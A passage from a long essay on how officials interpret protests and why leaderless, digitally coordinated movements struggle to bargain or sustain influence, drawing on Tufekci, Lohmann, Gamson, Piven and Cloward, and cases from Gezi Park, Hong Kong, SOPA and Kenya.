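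Afterwards, though, Tea Party activists learned which committee controlled a bill, where it could be blocked and whom to phone on which day. Researchers who studied them compared their grasp of procedure to that of specialist political scientists. The activists also challenged Republican incumbents in primaries, where turnout is low and a few thousand determined voters can decide the result. The Tea Party caucus in the House of Representatives grew to as many as 60 members, and other Republicans moved to the right to avoid a primary challenge.

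Wealthy donors helped the Tea Party, and its supporters were richer than average. Tufekci replies that donors alone can't make people vote in a primary. She puts more weight on political culture, since Tea Party activists wanted representatives who would do as they asked, while Occupy's most outspoken members rejected representation. That seems right, but it weakens any simple version of her theory, because both movements gathered crowds online in a few months and only the Tea Party quickly became dangerous to politicians. A Republican congressman couldn't have predicted that from the size of the rallies in April 2009.

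### What an official should conclude from a march

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a march should change an official's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an official thinks that 20 percent of movements are strong enough to punish him. When coordination is difficult, 60 percent of strong movements and 5 percent of weak ones manage to stage a huge march. Cheap coordination raises those figures to 90 percent and 45 percent. Out of 100 movements, 20 are strong and 80 are weak, which gives:

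| | Coordination is difficult | Coordination is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong movements that stage a huge march | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Weak movements that stage a huge march | 4 of 80 | 36 of 80 |
| Chance that a movement with a huge march is strong | 12 of 16, or 75% | 18 of 54, or 33% |

The first result is (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.75. If the official would rather concede than run a 50 percent risk of punishment, he concedes in the first case and waits in the second, although the two marches look identical to him.

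The result depends on the ratio between the two rates. Strong movements were once 12 times as likely as weak ones to stage the march, and now they are only twice as likely. If digital tools had raised both rates in the same proportion, the march would be as persuasive as before, however easy it had become. The march is still some evidence of strength, since it raises the chance that a movement is strong from 20 percent to 33 percent. The absence of a huge march is now stronger evidence of weakness, because a movement that staged none used to have a 9.5 percent chance of being strong and now has about a 4 percent chance.

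In this example, there are as many strong movements as before, none of them weaker, and more of them can fill a square. But the official can't tell them apart from the 36 weak movements that can fill one too. To stand out, a strong movement would have to do something that weak ones still find difficult. Suppose that six months later, half of the strong movements that marched are still holding meetings in marginal districts, but only one in twenty of the weak ones are. That would leave nine strong movements and about two weak ones, so the official's estimate of the chance that a movement that had done both was strong would rise to 83 percent.

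Tufekci's theory goes further than this arithmetic, because she thinks preparation also trained people, in addition to revealing who was already capable. Montgomery had 68 organizations before anyone printed a leaflet, so the boycott partly showed strength that already existed. If preparation mostly revealed strength, digital tools have made strong movements harder to recognize. If it mostly trained people, the tools have also made movements weaker, because activists who skip the dull work miss training that better publicity can't replace. The cases she describes fit both explanations.

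### Lohmann's model of costly action

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) used game theory to ask why a leader would pay attention to protesters. In her model, people have private information relevant to a policy choice. Taking political action requires some sacrifice from them, and the leader can see only how many people act.

Some of the turnout is uninformative because some extremists protest whatever their private information suggests, to push the leader their way. Other extremists stay home, hoping she will make an uninformed decision. Moderates who barely prefer one policy to the other don't think the trip is worth it. The remaining group, the activist moderates, protest only when their information gives them a reason to. The leader subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout to estimate how many activist moderates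 protested, and changes policy if that estimate passes a threshold.

To use invented numbers again, suppose the official expects 30,000 committed opponents at any march and will change course if at least 20,000 moderates join them. She then needs to see at least 50,000 people, so a crowd of 60,000 would persuade her. If a messaging app later lets the committed opponents bring 60,000 people on their own, she can't tell from a crowd of that size whether any moderates came. Easier coordination raises the turnout she expects, and only turnout above that level can persuade her.

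*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) likewise treats activists as noise in the turnout a policymaker observes. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995), people can turn out for or against the status quo, so the policymaker also learns from those who stay home.

These models support the idea that officials should discount easy turnout. But Lohmann's leader wants to know what ordinary people have found out about a policy, while Tufekci's official wants to know whether the movement can hurt him. The same crowd can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on the other. When protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013, the polling firm KONDA found that 93 percent of participants had come as ordinary citizens rather than on behalf of an organization. That would suggest to Lohmann's leader that there was real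 discontent well beyond the usual activists, but it would suggest to Tufekci's official that nobody had yet organized the protesters to vote. The ruling party won two major elections within a year.

Easier coordination might even make protests more informative in Lohmann's sense, if it mostly brings out moderates who used to find protesting too much trouble. The leader in her model would then understand public opinion better, and the protesters would gain influence without being able to threaten anyone.

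### What moves legislators in practice

Some evidence suggests that legislators respond more to protests that are harder for participants to stage. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2020) compared votes in the US Congress between 1991 and early 1997 with civil rights, minority and civil liberties protests reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of people who didn't protest, and they favored low-income, minority and grassroots protesters over better-resourced ones. Gause argues that a rich group can protest about something it cares little about, while a poor group can't. Poor groups that do protest are also likely to remember the legislator's response at the next election. Her book *The Advantage of Disadvantage* adds that a legislator's party, race or electoral vulnerability changes the strength of the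 response but seldom its direction.

The votes Gause studied came before social media, so they can't show that legislators have since learned to discount easy protests. Her study also concerns how much people care, and a poor community can care intensely without being organized enough to act on it. Gause is cautious about what a sympathetic vote achieves. UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* recounts that after the George Floyd protests of 2020, she saw a gap between legislators' wish to address policing and meaningful improvements.

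Two Belgian experiments varied the protest itself. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) visited 269 national and regional politicians and showed each two invented television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports differed in how many people marched and in whether the marchers agreed on a message, stayed peaceful, and had another protest planned.

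A large crowd raised politicians' willingness to act by 0.44 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and a united message raised it by 0.35. Both also made politicians see the issue as more important and agree more with the protesters. Peaceful conduct increased only their agreement. The promise of another march the following week was the closest thing in the experiment to evidence that the protesters would persist. It had little effect except on whether politicians would mention the protest to colleagues.

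That fits poorly with Tufekci's theory, in which officials should care whether a movement will last. The result for unity fits better, because a crowd with one message may have an organization behind it. The result for size is ambiguous. The small march had about 500 people, "much less" than expected, and the large one had more than 5,000, which was more than expected. Politicians may have been reacting to the surprise as much as to the number, as Lohmann's model would predict. Their existing views mattered far more than anything the marchers did.

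Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians how they would react to a housing protest. They were less likely to ignore a protest of 500 people than one of 10, and more likely to raise it within their party and to want police there, but they weren't significantly more willing to listen to the protesters or meet them. A specific demand, which Leuschner had expected politicians to take as a sign of organization, made no difference. Politicians responded better to a peaceful protest than to one in which some participants squatted in an empty house, though left-wing politicians were equally willing to listen in both cases. Squatting takes more effort and risk than chanting in the street, so politicians evidently don't reward effort and risk for their own sake.

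Officials' reaction to a crowd's size resembles a mechanism that Rasmusen (1993) proposed, in which a protest that takes money or effort to organize gives politicians no useful information but prompts them to look into the matter. Whether they change their minds then depends on what they find.

Both experiments measured what politicians said they would do after reading or watching something for about a minute. Neither varied how organizers gathered the crowd, which is what Tufekci's argument is about. To test it directly, researchers could show officials the same march and tell half that strangers had arranged it online in a week, and the other half that local groups had spent a year preparing it.

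### When officials misread the signal

Officials can get the inference wrong in either direction. In January 2012, websites protested against SOPA and PIPA, two bills in Congress that would have forced internet companies to block material that infringed copyright. According to Tufekci, Google and Tumblr offered visitors a free call to their representative. Thousands of people called, a congressional staffer told her that members "freaked out", and almost all the bills' supporters changed sides.

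Tufekci thinks Congress mistook the calls for a powerful movement from below, when much of the power belonged to the companies that had made calling so easy. In the invented example, legislators were still using the earlier figures of 60 and 5 percent. She expected the same tactic to frighten them less next time. If she's right, a new way to gather people works best while officials are still learning how easy it is. But legislators who gave way may not have made a mistake, because opposition from large companies is a good reason to worry about a bill even if the calls aren't.

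The opposite error is to dismiss a movement because it formed online. About 150 people protested against the police in Cairo in January 2010, and a few thousand did a year later, which looked like a small difference in a city of seven million. But hundreds of thousands of Egyptians had replied "yes" to a Facebook invitation to the 2011 protest, and Tunisians had just overthrown their president. Replying took little effort, yet both the government and the protesters learned from the replies that discontent was widespread. Hosni Mubarak fell within three weeks.

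### Forgotten failures and later growth

The Montgomery bus boycott and the March on Washington are famous because they worked. Slow campaigns that collapsed left little trace, while failures online are easy to count. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street*, by Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, follows thousands of petitions that almost nobody signed, which was possible because the website kept them all. Comparing the best-known successes of the 1950s and 1960s with every hashtag of the 2010s makes slow organizing look more reliable than it was.

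Tufekci herself mentions one large disappointment from before the internet, Richard Nixon's landslide reelection in 1972 after years of mass protest against the Vietnam War. Still, earlier research that Wouters and Walgrave review found that larger peace demonstrations had sped up action in Congress.

The argument also risks becoming circular if researchers infer capacity from the outcome. They might conclude that the 2003 marchers lacked capacity because Bush ignored them and kept his job, and that the Montgomery boycotters had it because segregation fell there. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure capacity before the outcome, for instance by counting trained local leaders, money set aside for a long strike, or supporters registered to vote in marginal districts.

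The Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, provide better evidence. Rain, which had nothing to do with local politics, kept people away from some of them, creating something close to an experiment. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compares places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. In the dry places, the local movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a study of climate protest in Germany, cites this work as evidence that protests can affect policy, but reports no solid evidence that climate protests had yet done so.

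Rain can't change how strong a movement already is. If the rallies had only signaled existing strength, low turnout on a wet day might have misled some politicians, but it shouldn't have altered how many people voted Republican 18 months later. The rallies themselves must have created some of the movement's capacity, probably because people met there and went on working together. That supports Tufekci's view that a big protest can now be the start of a movement. It also means an official who judged the Tea Party by the eight weeks of preparation behind its first rallies would have underestimated it.

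## Why leaderless movements struggle to change tactics and to bargain

After the rallies of April 2009, Tea Party activists moved on to committee votes and primary elections. Many later movements drew far bigger crowds but couldn't agree on a next step, or on what they would accept in return for ending their protests. They had no way to make decisions that most participants would accept as binding.

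### Gezi Park and the tactical freeze

In 2013 a few people camped in Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from razing it. After the authorities burned their tents early one morning, hundreds of thousands of people around the country joined the protest within days. Toward the end of the occupation, the government invited a delegation to talks, and nobody knew who should go.

One prominent group in the park represented more than a hundred nongovernmental organizations, but protesters told Tufekci that they hadn't elected it and often didn't want to delegate decisions to anyone. The government first invited people with no connection to the movement, including television actors, and protesters in the park jeered. It then invited activists and leaders of participating organizations, whom many protesters found more credible, but the government was still choosing whom it would negotiate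 with.

The delegation met the prime minister in Ankara. Around 3 a.m., protesters watched on a large screen as a delegate explained the offer, a national plebiscite on the future of the park. Some clapped and others booed. The next day they split into groups of several hundred and talked for about nine hours, but they had never settled who could take part or how they would reach a decision. Some organizations wanted to declare victory and leave a single tent behind, while other people thought the offer was a trick. By the following day, some were taking down tents while others stayed. The prime minister told a rally of his supporters that the protesters had received their offer and should leave, and a few hours later the police drove them out.

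Supporters then held forums in neighborhood parks, hoping to recreate what they called the spirit of Gezi. The forums didn't develop a way to make decisions either. Ordinary people gradually stopped coming, and those who remained were younger people with time to spare and committed members of fringe groups.

The result was the tactical freeze that Tufekci also saw in Occupy. People who join a protest have agreed only to its initial tactic, such as occupying a park. When an offer or a police raid changes the situation, they disagree about what to do and have no vote or leader to settle it. Each person decides alone whether to stay or leave. Those who want to continue return to the original tactic because it is the only one everyone accepted. Many also remember the occupation as one of the best experiences of their lives. In Egypt, young activists spent two years after Mubarak fell trying to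 occupy Tahrir Square again, with smaller crowds each time. Many boycotted the first elections after his fall.

A tactic becomes less effective with repetition because opponents learn to deal with it. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, describes how Southern officials used lawsuits and harassment to weaken bus boycotts after Montgomery. The civil rights movement then slowed until students began sit-ins in 1960.

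The civil rights movement's leaders could change tactics even when they disagreed. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, they planned to fill the jails but couldn't find enough volunteers, and they argued over whether to let children march. While Martin Luther King was out of town, other leaders began including children. King accepted the decision when he came back, and the campaign went on to disrupt the city.

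A leaderless movement can also change tactics if a small group acts without permission. In Spain, activists from the 2011 protests started a political party, Podemos, despite resistance from others in the movement. But when others strongly oppose such a group, nobody can settle the dispute.

It's hard to say how much the freeze set back the Gezi protesters. Officials told Tufekci they had been split. Some wanted to negotiate an end to the protests, while others opposed any concession because it might encourage more. A united movement might have secured the plebiscite, or the police might have come anyway. The park survived, at least for a time.

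### Hong Kong and the bargaining problem

Hong Kong's 2019 protests began over a bill that would have let the government send suspects to mainland China. The sociologist Ming-sho Ho has catalogued 1,770 protests, 63 percent of which had no official sponsor or organizer (Veg 2026, *Three Vistas of Hong Kong*). In June, the protesters settled on five demands. They wanted the government to withdraw the bill, stop calling the protests riots, release and drop charges against those arrested, open an independent inquiry into the police, and move toward universal suffrage.

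Bernard Chan, a government adviser, spent that summer looking for someone who could make a deal. He often heard that the protests would stop if the city's leader, Carrie Lam, met even two of the five demands. But no protester he met could promise that the others would go home. "You alone stopping is not enough – who am I negotiating with?" he said in an interview in the Macau Daily Times, *In leaderless movement, officials don’t know who to negotiate with*.

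A bargain would have required someone to choose which two demands mattered most, accept an offer on them and get the crowd to stop. The ability to stop the crowd affects whether a government has reason to concede at all. Suppose continued protest would do a government 100 units of harm, and conceding would do it 40. If an organization can end 80 percent of the protest, conceding prevents 80 units of harm and the government is better off doing it. If only 20 percent of the protest would end, conceding prevents 20 units and the government does better to refuse. Conceding is worthwhile only if the share of the protest it ends is larger than the harm from conceding divided by the harm from continued protest, which is 40 percent here. A smaller protest whose leaders can call it off may therefore win more than a larger one without such leaders.

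A concession can also work without a negotiator if it satisfies enough people individually. Lam shelved the bill in mid-June, when it was still the protesters' main grievance, but she didn't formally withdraw it until September. By then many people were also angry about the police and wanted democratic reforms, and the protests continued.

Hong Kong's protesters voted on some decisions, but it was unclear whom the votes bound. On July 1, hundreds of thousands of people marched. Outside the legislature, a crowd of a few hundred debated for almost an hour, and about three quarters voted to break in, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hong Kong protests*. Five days earlier, a legislator and the student activist Joshua Wong had called a vote on whether to end a siege of the police headquarters, but the crowd refused to take part. The political scientist Edmund Cheng wasn't sure that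 the people who voted for the July break-in were the same people who vandalized the building. "Nobody can call someone off," he said. The problem can sometimes be solved, since protesters in Nepal used an online vote in 2025 to agree on whom to back as interim prime minister.

Chan's complaint may also have suited a government that didn't want to bargain. Students turned down Lam's offer to meet in July, but Jean-Pierre Cabestan, a political scientist in Hong Kong, doubted in September that the government wanted talks, much less concessions. Manuel (2019), in *The Hong Kong Government is as Leaderless as the Protesters*, described a similar lack of leadership in the government, since Beijing made the decisions that mattered. Delegates chosen by the protesters might have found nobody able to make a deal. But they could have proposed terms in public and made the government refuse them, which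 might have shown whether the lack of a negotiator was the obstacle.

### What leaderlessness protected

Hong Kong's protesters had good reason to avoid having leaders. The government had jailed the most prominent leaders of the city's 2014 occupation, so in 2019 people organized anonymously on the messaging app Telegram and the online forum LIHKG. Chinese state media blamed four elderly democrats for the unrest. One of them, Albert Ho, replied, "I hope that I could be so powerful." Police arrested Joshua Wong and other well-known activists that September, but the protests continued.

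A leaderless movement is also hard to buy off, because nobody can make a deal on its behalf. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, the authorities detained Wael Ghonim without realizing that he had founded the Facebook page where many protesters organized. After releasing him, they invited him and other young activists to the presidential palace, probably to find out what would buy them off or to frighten them. Ghonim was popular with the protesters in Tahrir Square but had no authority over them. Tufekci thinks he couldn't have betrayed the protest even if he had wanted to.

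Hong Kong's protesters adopted new tactics despite having no leaders. David Meyer, an American expert on social movements, warned in July that groups ruled by consensus find it hard to innovate: "Usually the easiest thing to agree on is what they've already been doing." But the protesters later occupied the airport, formed human chains across the city, boycotted pro-government businesses, started new unions and campaigned in local elections, which the opposition won by a landslide.

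They could do so partly because each group was free to try something without persuading everyone else. Peaceful protesters agreed not to condemn violent ones, who in turn agreed not to escalate peaceful events. The protesters in Gezi Park faced a choice that was harder to split between groups, because an occupation can't both accept and reject an offer. Tactical freeze therefore seems most likely when the whole movement has to change course together.

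Bargaining almost always requires that kind of joint decision. Cheng and Samson Yuen, whose book on the protests Veg also reviews, found that tactics became more radical while the demands stayed the same. In *Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong*, Lai and Sing (2020) credit the movement's scattered online forums with a useful division of labor, but also list the lack of legitimate representatives among its risks.

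Anonymity protected organizers better than ordinary protesters. Veg cites figures showing that by 2024 police had arrested 10,279 people over the protests and prosecutors had charged 2,961. Ho concludes that a movement that improvises collectively can rarely overcome a unified state response.

### Leaders nobody chose

A movement without official leaders still has people who influence it more than others do. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the feminist writer Jo Freeman (1972) made this point about the women's liberation movement, whose members had embraced small groups with no formal structure. She saw this as a natural reaction to an over-structured society, but one that had hardened into a dogma. She argued that "there is no such thing as a 'structureless' group", because people who spend time together for any purpose will eventually divide tasks, power and resources in some way,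 whatever their intentions.

If a group has no formal rules, power goes to those with time, friends and confidence. Members can't vote out a circle of friends who deny running anything, as they could an elected chair. Psych Safety's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* summarizes Freeman's remedies, which are to delegate authority by democratic procedures, hold the people who receive it to account, rotate and spread out tasks, and give everyone access to information and resources. She wanted to make power visible so that members could control it, which does not require a single boss.

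Cathy Levine disagreed with Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, which the magazine Black Rose published in 1974. She defended small leaderless groups as a way of organizing and called Freeman's essay destructive. Her defense is more convincing for a dozen people who know one another than for a crowd of thousands, most of whom will never meet the people directing it.

Something close to what Freeman described happened at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in November 2019, during a five-day standoff between protesters and police. *To Lead or Not to Lead* (He, 2020) draws on a professor's own observations there and her later interviews with students. The movement's rule against leaders, known as "no main stage", discouraged experienced and knowledgeable people from contributing. More radical voices, who didn't necessarily represent most protesters, in effect became the main stage and made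 uncompromising decisions that left less room to negotiate.

People become informal leaders on social media by attracting attention, and then face constant public criticism there. Ghonim joked that standing up to the mainstream on Twitter was harder than standing up to a dictator. He left social media for two years, mainly because people in his own movement attacked him.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Gezi and Hong Kong show how a lack of structure can hurt a movement, but two cases can't establish how often it does. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged some authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and asked which succeeded.

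Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it claimed to speak for gained something during the challenge or soon after. Combining the two gives four outcomes:

| | Opponents accept the group | Opponents don't accept the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Its people gain new advantages** | Full response | Preemption |
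| **Its people gain nothing** | Co-optation | Collapse |

According to Fuller, about 49 percent of the groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Successful groups tended to be more centralized and bureaucratic than the rest, and to have avoided splits. They were also more likely to have a single demand, to offer members a personal benefit for joining, and to use disruptive tactics, including violence.

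A leaderless crowd can win new advantages, but it can hardly win acceptance, because it has no spokesman for the other side to recognize. The withdrawal of Hong Kong's bill was what Gamson calls preemption, in which a group gains new advantages without acceptance. Acceptance is closer to what oversight requires, since an institution needs someone to whom it can answer questions year after year.

Gamson published his data with the book, which let other researchers check his conclusions. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, reviews four reanalyses:

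- Steedly and Foley (1979) examined many factors together. The strongest predictor of success was that a group didn't try to replace its opponent, followed by its number of allies, an absence of splits, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to impose sanctions.
- Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that things under a group's control mattered more than outside support or the general situation. Organization was important, but beliefs and goals were more so.
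- Frey and colleagues (1992) again found that groups did better if they avoided splits and didn't try to replace their opponents.
- Goldstone (1980) found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on its success, and argued that broad national crises were what mattered.

The first three support Gamson's general view that groups can improve their own chances. They give less support to bureaucracy and centralization, neither of which is on Steedly and Foley's list. The evidence for unity is stronger, though a group may split because it is losing.

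Gamson's sample supports only limited conclusions because it is small, a large share of it is trade unions, and one group's victory may have helped another. A bigger problem for judging digitally coordinated publics is that all 53 groups were organizations of some kind. Gamson could compare tightly run groups with loosely run ones, but his data included no leaderless protests like the one at Gezi Park.

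### Piven and Cloward's case for disruption

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied unemployed workers and industrial strikers in the 1930s, the Southern civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s. They concluded that what people won was "a response to their turbulence and not to their organized numbers" (quoted in Bicycle Research Project, *76*, 2013).

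Poor people have little money or influence to offer a politician, but institutions depend on them to work, pay rent and obey the law. When large numbers stop doing so, officials may have to make concessions to restore order. Such moments are rare and short, and organizers who spend them signing up members and building an office use up the only time when poor people have this leverage.

The organization then becomes a restraint. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of the argument, its leaders get drawn into coalitions and grievance procedures and play down confrontation in favor of more sophisticated negotiations. In Piven and Cloward's view, the person Chan was looking for would have been bad for the protesters. A leader able to send the crowd home would have given up what frightened the government, perhaps in return for promises it could later break.

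But in their earlier work on welfare, they argued that governments usually withdraw such concessions once the turmoil subsides. A movement that leaves no organization behind can do little about that except wait for the next revolt.

The evidence on disruption is mixed. After the American urban riots of the 1960s, one study found that cities spent more on controlling and punishing rioters, while another linked riots to growth in the number of people receiving welfare. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) concludes that this research can't settle whether riots helped the cities' residents. The political scientist James Button found that violence was more likely to bring change when the aims were limited and clear, much of the public sympathized with them, and others were pressing the same aims by conventional means.

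Gamson, like Piven and Cloward, associates disruption with success, but the two sides disagree about whether organization sustains disruption or suppresses it. The Montgomery bus boycott was part of one of the four movements Piven and Cloward studied, yet its disruption depended on many organized people to run the carpools.

### Bevins on the protests of the 2010s

The journalist Vincent Bevins updated the argument in *If We Burn* (2023), a history of mass protest in ten countries between 2010 and 2020. More people may have protested in that decade than in any before it, but most didn't get what they wanted, and some got the opposite. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, most of the movements followed a "horizontal" model that rejected hierarchy, leaders, fixed programs and negotiation with governments.

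Bevins writes most about Brazil, where a 2013 protest against higher transit fares grew to include many other grievances. Such crowds had no agreed spokesman or program, so journalists could decide what the protests were about, and conservative groups could join and redirect them. A 2024 review of the book in Radical Philosophy describes a recurring pattern in which secular progressives at first make up a large part of a mixed, leaderless crowd. An Egyptian activist told Bevins that people in New York or Paris might get a media or academic career out of a failed leaderless uprising, while elsewhere their friends end up in prison or dead.

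According to McIlhagga's (2023) summary of the book, he concludes that protesters should rely less on spontaneity and put more work into associations, unions and parties with a definite program. Such groups would exist before the crowd gathered and could act when a government began to fall. His claim is stronger than Tufekci's because it concerns who takes power as well as who can negotiate.

Bernes, in *What Was to Be Done*, objects that an organization able to direct an uprising would have become a target for the army. It would have needed to be very strong to survive without bargaining away its power, and few such organizations exist when a revolt begins. Bernes also doubts that ideology was the main reason protesters behaved as they did. If people turn to leaderless protest because unions and parties are already weak or banned, advice to build them is sensible but leaves out how to do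 it.

Bevins's cases also can't show how much the horizontal model contributed to the failures, because he didn't compare them with well-organized movements that faced similar governments in the same years. Armed rebellions, which usually have commanders, became less successful in that decade too.

### Evidence that could separate these positions

The three explanations predict different results for campaigns that cause equal disruption. If Gamson is right, the better-organized campaigns should win more. Piven and Cloward would expect organization to add little, and concessions to stop once leaders start to calm the protest. If Goldstone is right, organized and unorganized campaigns should both win during national crises and lose at other times.

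Strikes come closest to a fair test of whether organization helps or hinders protest, because workers can strike with or without a union. Giugni's 1994 review cites a study by Conell of strikes in late nineteenth-century Massachusetts, which found that union-sponsored strikes lasted longer and succeeded more often. That counts against the idea that organization suppresses disruption, although unions may have chosen to sponsor the strikes most likely to win. In France, Shorter and Tilly found that high levels of unionization tended to lead to compromise. That finding could support either view, because a union can make a deal that a crowd can't, but it may also settle for less than the strikers might have won.

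Which tactics work may also depend on the target. Cress and Snow compared organizations of homeless people in American cities. Fuller reports that the successful ones either used disruption and had allies on the city council, or avoided disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Where a group had both the allies and the agency, its choice of tactics made no difference.

To study the bargaining problem, researchers would need to know what the target offered, who answered, and how much protest continued afterwards. Ho's catalogue could supply part of this for Hong Kong, because it covers the months before and after Lam withdrew the bill and separates protests with organizers from those without. If a lack of leaders kept the protests going, those with organizers should have declined more sharply after the withdrawal than those without. Researchers would have to allow for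 police bans, which are easier to enforce against a march with a named organizer. If both kinds continued at the same rate, the more likely explanation is that Lam had offered too little, and a negotiator with full authority would probably have turned her down too.

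## Why stopping a decision is easier than supervising an institution

Hong Kong's protesters had nobody who could bargain for them, but they stopped the extradition bill. Other movements that formed online have won in a similar way, some within weeks. Websites and their users stopped two American copyright bills in January 2012, and young Kenyans stopped a tax bill in June 2024. Crowds also helped bring down governments in Bangladesh in 2024 and in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025.

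These movements either blocked a single decision or removed a leader. Supervising an institution requires influencing its decisions over years, and none of the movements has clearly done that.

### Why a shared "no" is enough

People can agree to reject a proposal without agreeing on what to do instead. Suppose a government wants to close a budget gap with a new tax, and 70 of every 100 citizens oppose it. Twenty-five of them would rather cut spending, 25 would tax the rich and 20 would borrow. All 70 can campaign together against the tax, though no alternative has more than 25 supporters. If they win, the old law stays in force and they don't have to write a new one, but the government still has to close the gap.

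Legislatures also give opponents several chances to stop a bill. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, and a campaign has a 30 percent chance of stopping it at each. The bill survives all five only about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). A movement trying to pass its own law through the same stages will therefore fail about five times out of six, even with a 70 percent chance of success at each.

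The demand that a leader leave office is also yes-or-no, and everyone can see when it has been met. Soldiers and ministers have to choose a side only once, while the crowd is at its largest.

Supervising an institution involves hundreds of decisions, most of them dull. Somebody has to read the drafts, know which official can change them, decide which are worth contesting, and turn up when nobody else does. A crowd may well include people who can do this work, but it has no way to assign it to them or pay them.

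### Thirteen quiet years after SOPA

The campaign against the copyright bills SOPA and PIPA lasted much longer than the one-day blackout that people remember. In September 2010, Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch introduced an earlier bill to make it easier for the Justice Department to shut down websites offering pirated films and music. It had support from both parties, Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce. SOPA in the House and PIPA in the Senate followed. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia shut down its site for a day in protest, several million people phoned or emailed Congress, and Congress dropped the bills.

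*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) mapped 9,757 online stories from those 17 months. It found that small technology news sites, established nonprofits and individuals did the watchdog work usually associated with the press. Busier sites then passed their arguments to larger audiences. Opponents ranged from Tea Party Patriots to traditional liberals. By the day of the blackout, experts had been explaining the bills for more than a year, and callers only had to repeat the conclusion. Benkler and colleagues warned that the result might not generalize, because the subject fascinated people with technical skills and opponents only needed to block one proposal in a system with many opportunities for a veto.

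The backlash against SOPA and PIPA kept similar bills dormant in the United States for many years, according to the R Street Institute's *ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy*. In January 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a bill that would let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers block foreign piracy sites. Her office's *Rep. Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy* quotes her as saying she was "at the center of the successful effort" against SOPA. In July, four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill, according to IPWatchdog's *Bipartisan Bill Would Allow Courts to Compel ISP Blocking* (2025). R Street opposes site blocking but considers the 2025 proposals far narrower than SOPA and PIPA.

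The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, blamed the revival on fading institutional memory. In December 2025 it noted that none of that year's three drafts had got far beyond a press release. But PYMNTS has since described an effort to merge the House and Senate versions and extend them to the companies that translate web addresses into network locations. Butler (2026), in *Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, wrote in July that Congress was considering several site-blocking bills. He leads a coalition against them, so he has a reason to emphasize the threat. Still, the opponents of 2012 evidently have to make their case again, to a Congress with many new members.

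### Kenya's tax bill and its successors

Kenya's government proposes tax changes in a finance bill every year. According to JURIST's *Gen Z Leads Digital Uprising Against Economic Injustice in Kenya* (2024), opposition leader Raila Odinga organized the protests against the 2023 bill, which became law anyway. People began organizing against the 2024 bill under the hashtag #RejectFinanceBill2024 on May 13, according to allAfrica, and street protests followed on June 18. No party led them. On June 25, protesters broke into Parliament, and President William Ruto soon withdrew the bill and dismissed his cabinet. At least 63 people died in the protests.

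A leaderless public had therefore won where an established party had lost a year earlier. Having no party probably helped, because Kenyan parties draw much of their support from particular ethnic groups, and these protesters called themselves "tribeless".

The government then recovered much of what it had given up. *What Gen Z protests reveal about Kenya’s democracy* (Mitullah, Otele and Kanyinga, 2026) describes how several dismissed ministers got other senior posts and how Ruto brought Odinga's allies into government. In December 2024 Ruto signed two tax acts that reintroduced some of the proposals he had withdrawn in June, according to the law firm alliance ALN's *Analysis of the tax changes introduced by the Tax Laws Amendment Act*.

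The 2025 finance bill was cautious and was expected to raise 25 to 35 billion shillings. The 2026 bill was meant to raise about 98.9 billion, according to Africa Is Country's *Kenya's litmus test* (2026). It would have raised the duty on mobile phones from 10 to 25 percent and moved many goods from "zero-rated" to "exempt" status for value-added tax. Shoppers aren't charged the tax on either kind, but sellers of exempt goods can't reclaim the tax they paid on their own supplies, so prices tend to rise. Kamau, in *Tone-deaf*, presented the change as one of the measures Kenyans had protested against in 2024.

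Members of Parliament dropped the phone duty and, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported, a tax on person-to-person digital transfers. They passed the rest of the bill by 122 votes to 40 on June 18, 2026, according to *Big split after MPs pass tax law* (Awich, 2026). Ruto signed it five days later, just before the second anniversary of the break-in.

### Who fills the vacancy when a leader falls

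Chenoweth would count the falls of the governments in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar as successes, but what the protesters gained depended on who took over.

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of the country's independence fighters. After a lethal crackdown, they settled on a single demand, that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign, and she fled on August 5. Under an interim government, the main parties negotiated the July National Charter of 2025 to address the movement's broader hopes. It would limit a prime minister to ten years in office, protect the independence of judges and the election commission, and create a second chamber of parliament. In February 2026 nearly 68 percent of voters approved it in a referendum.

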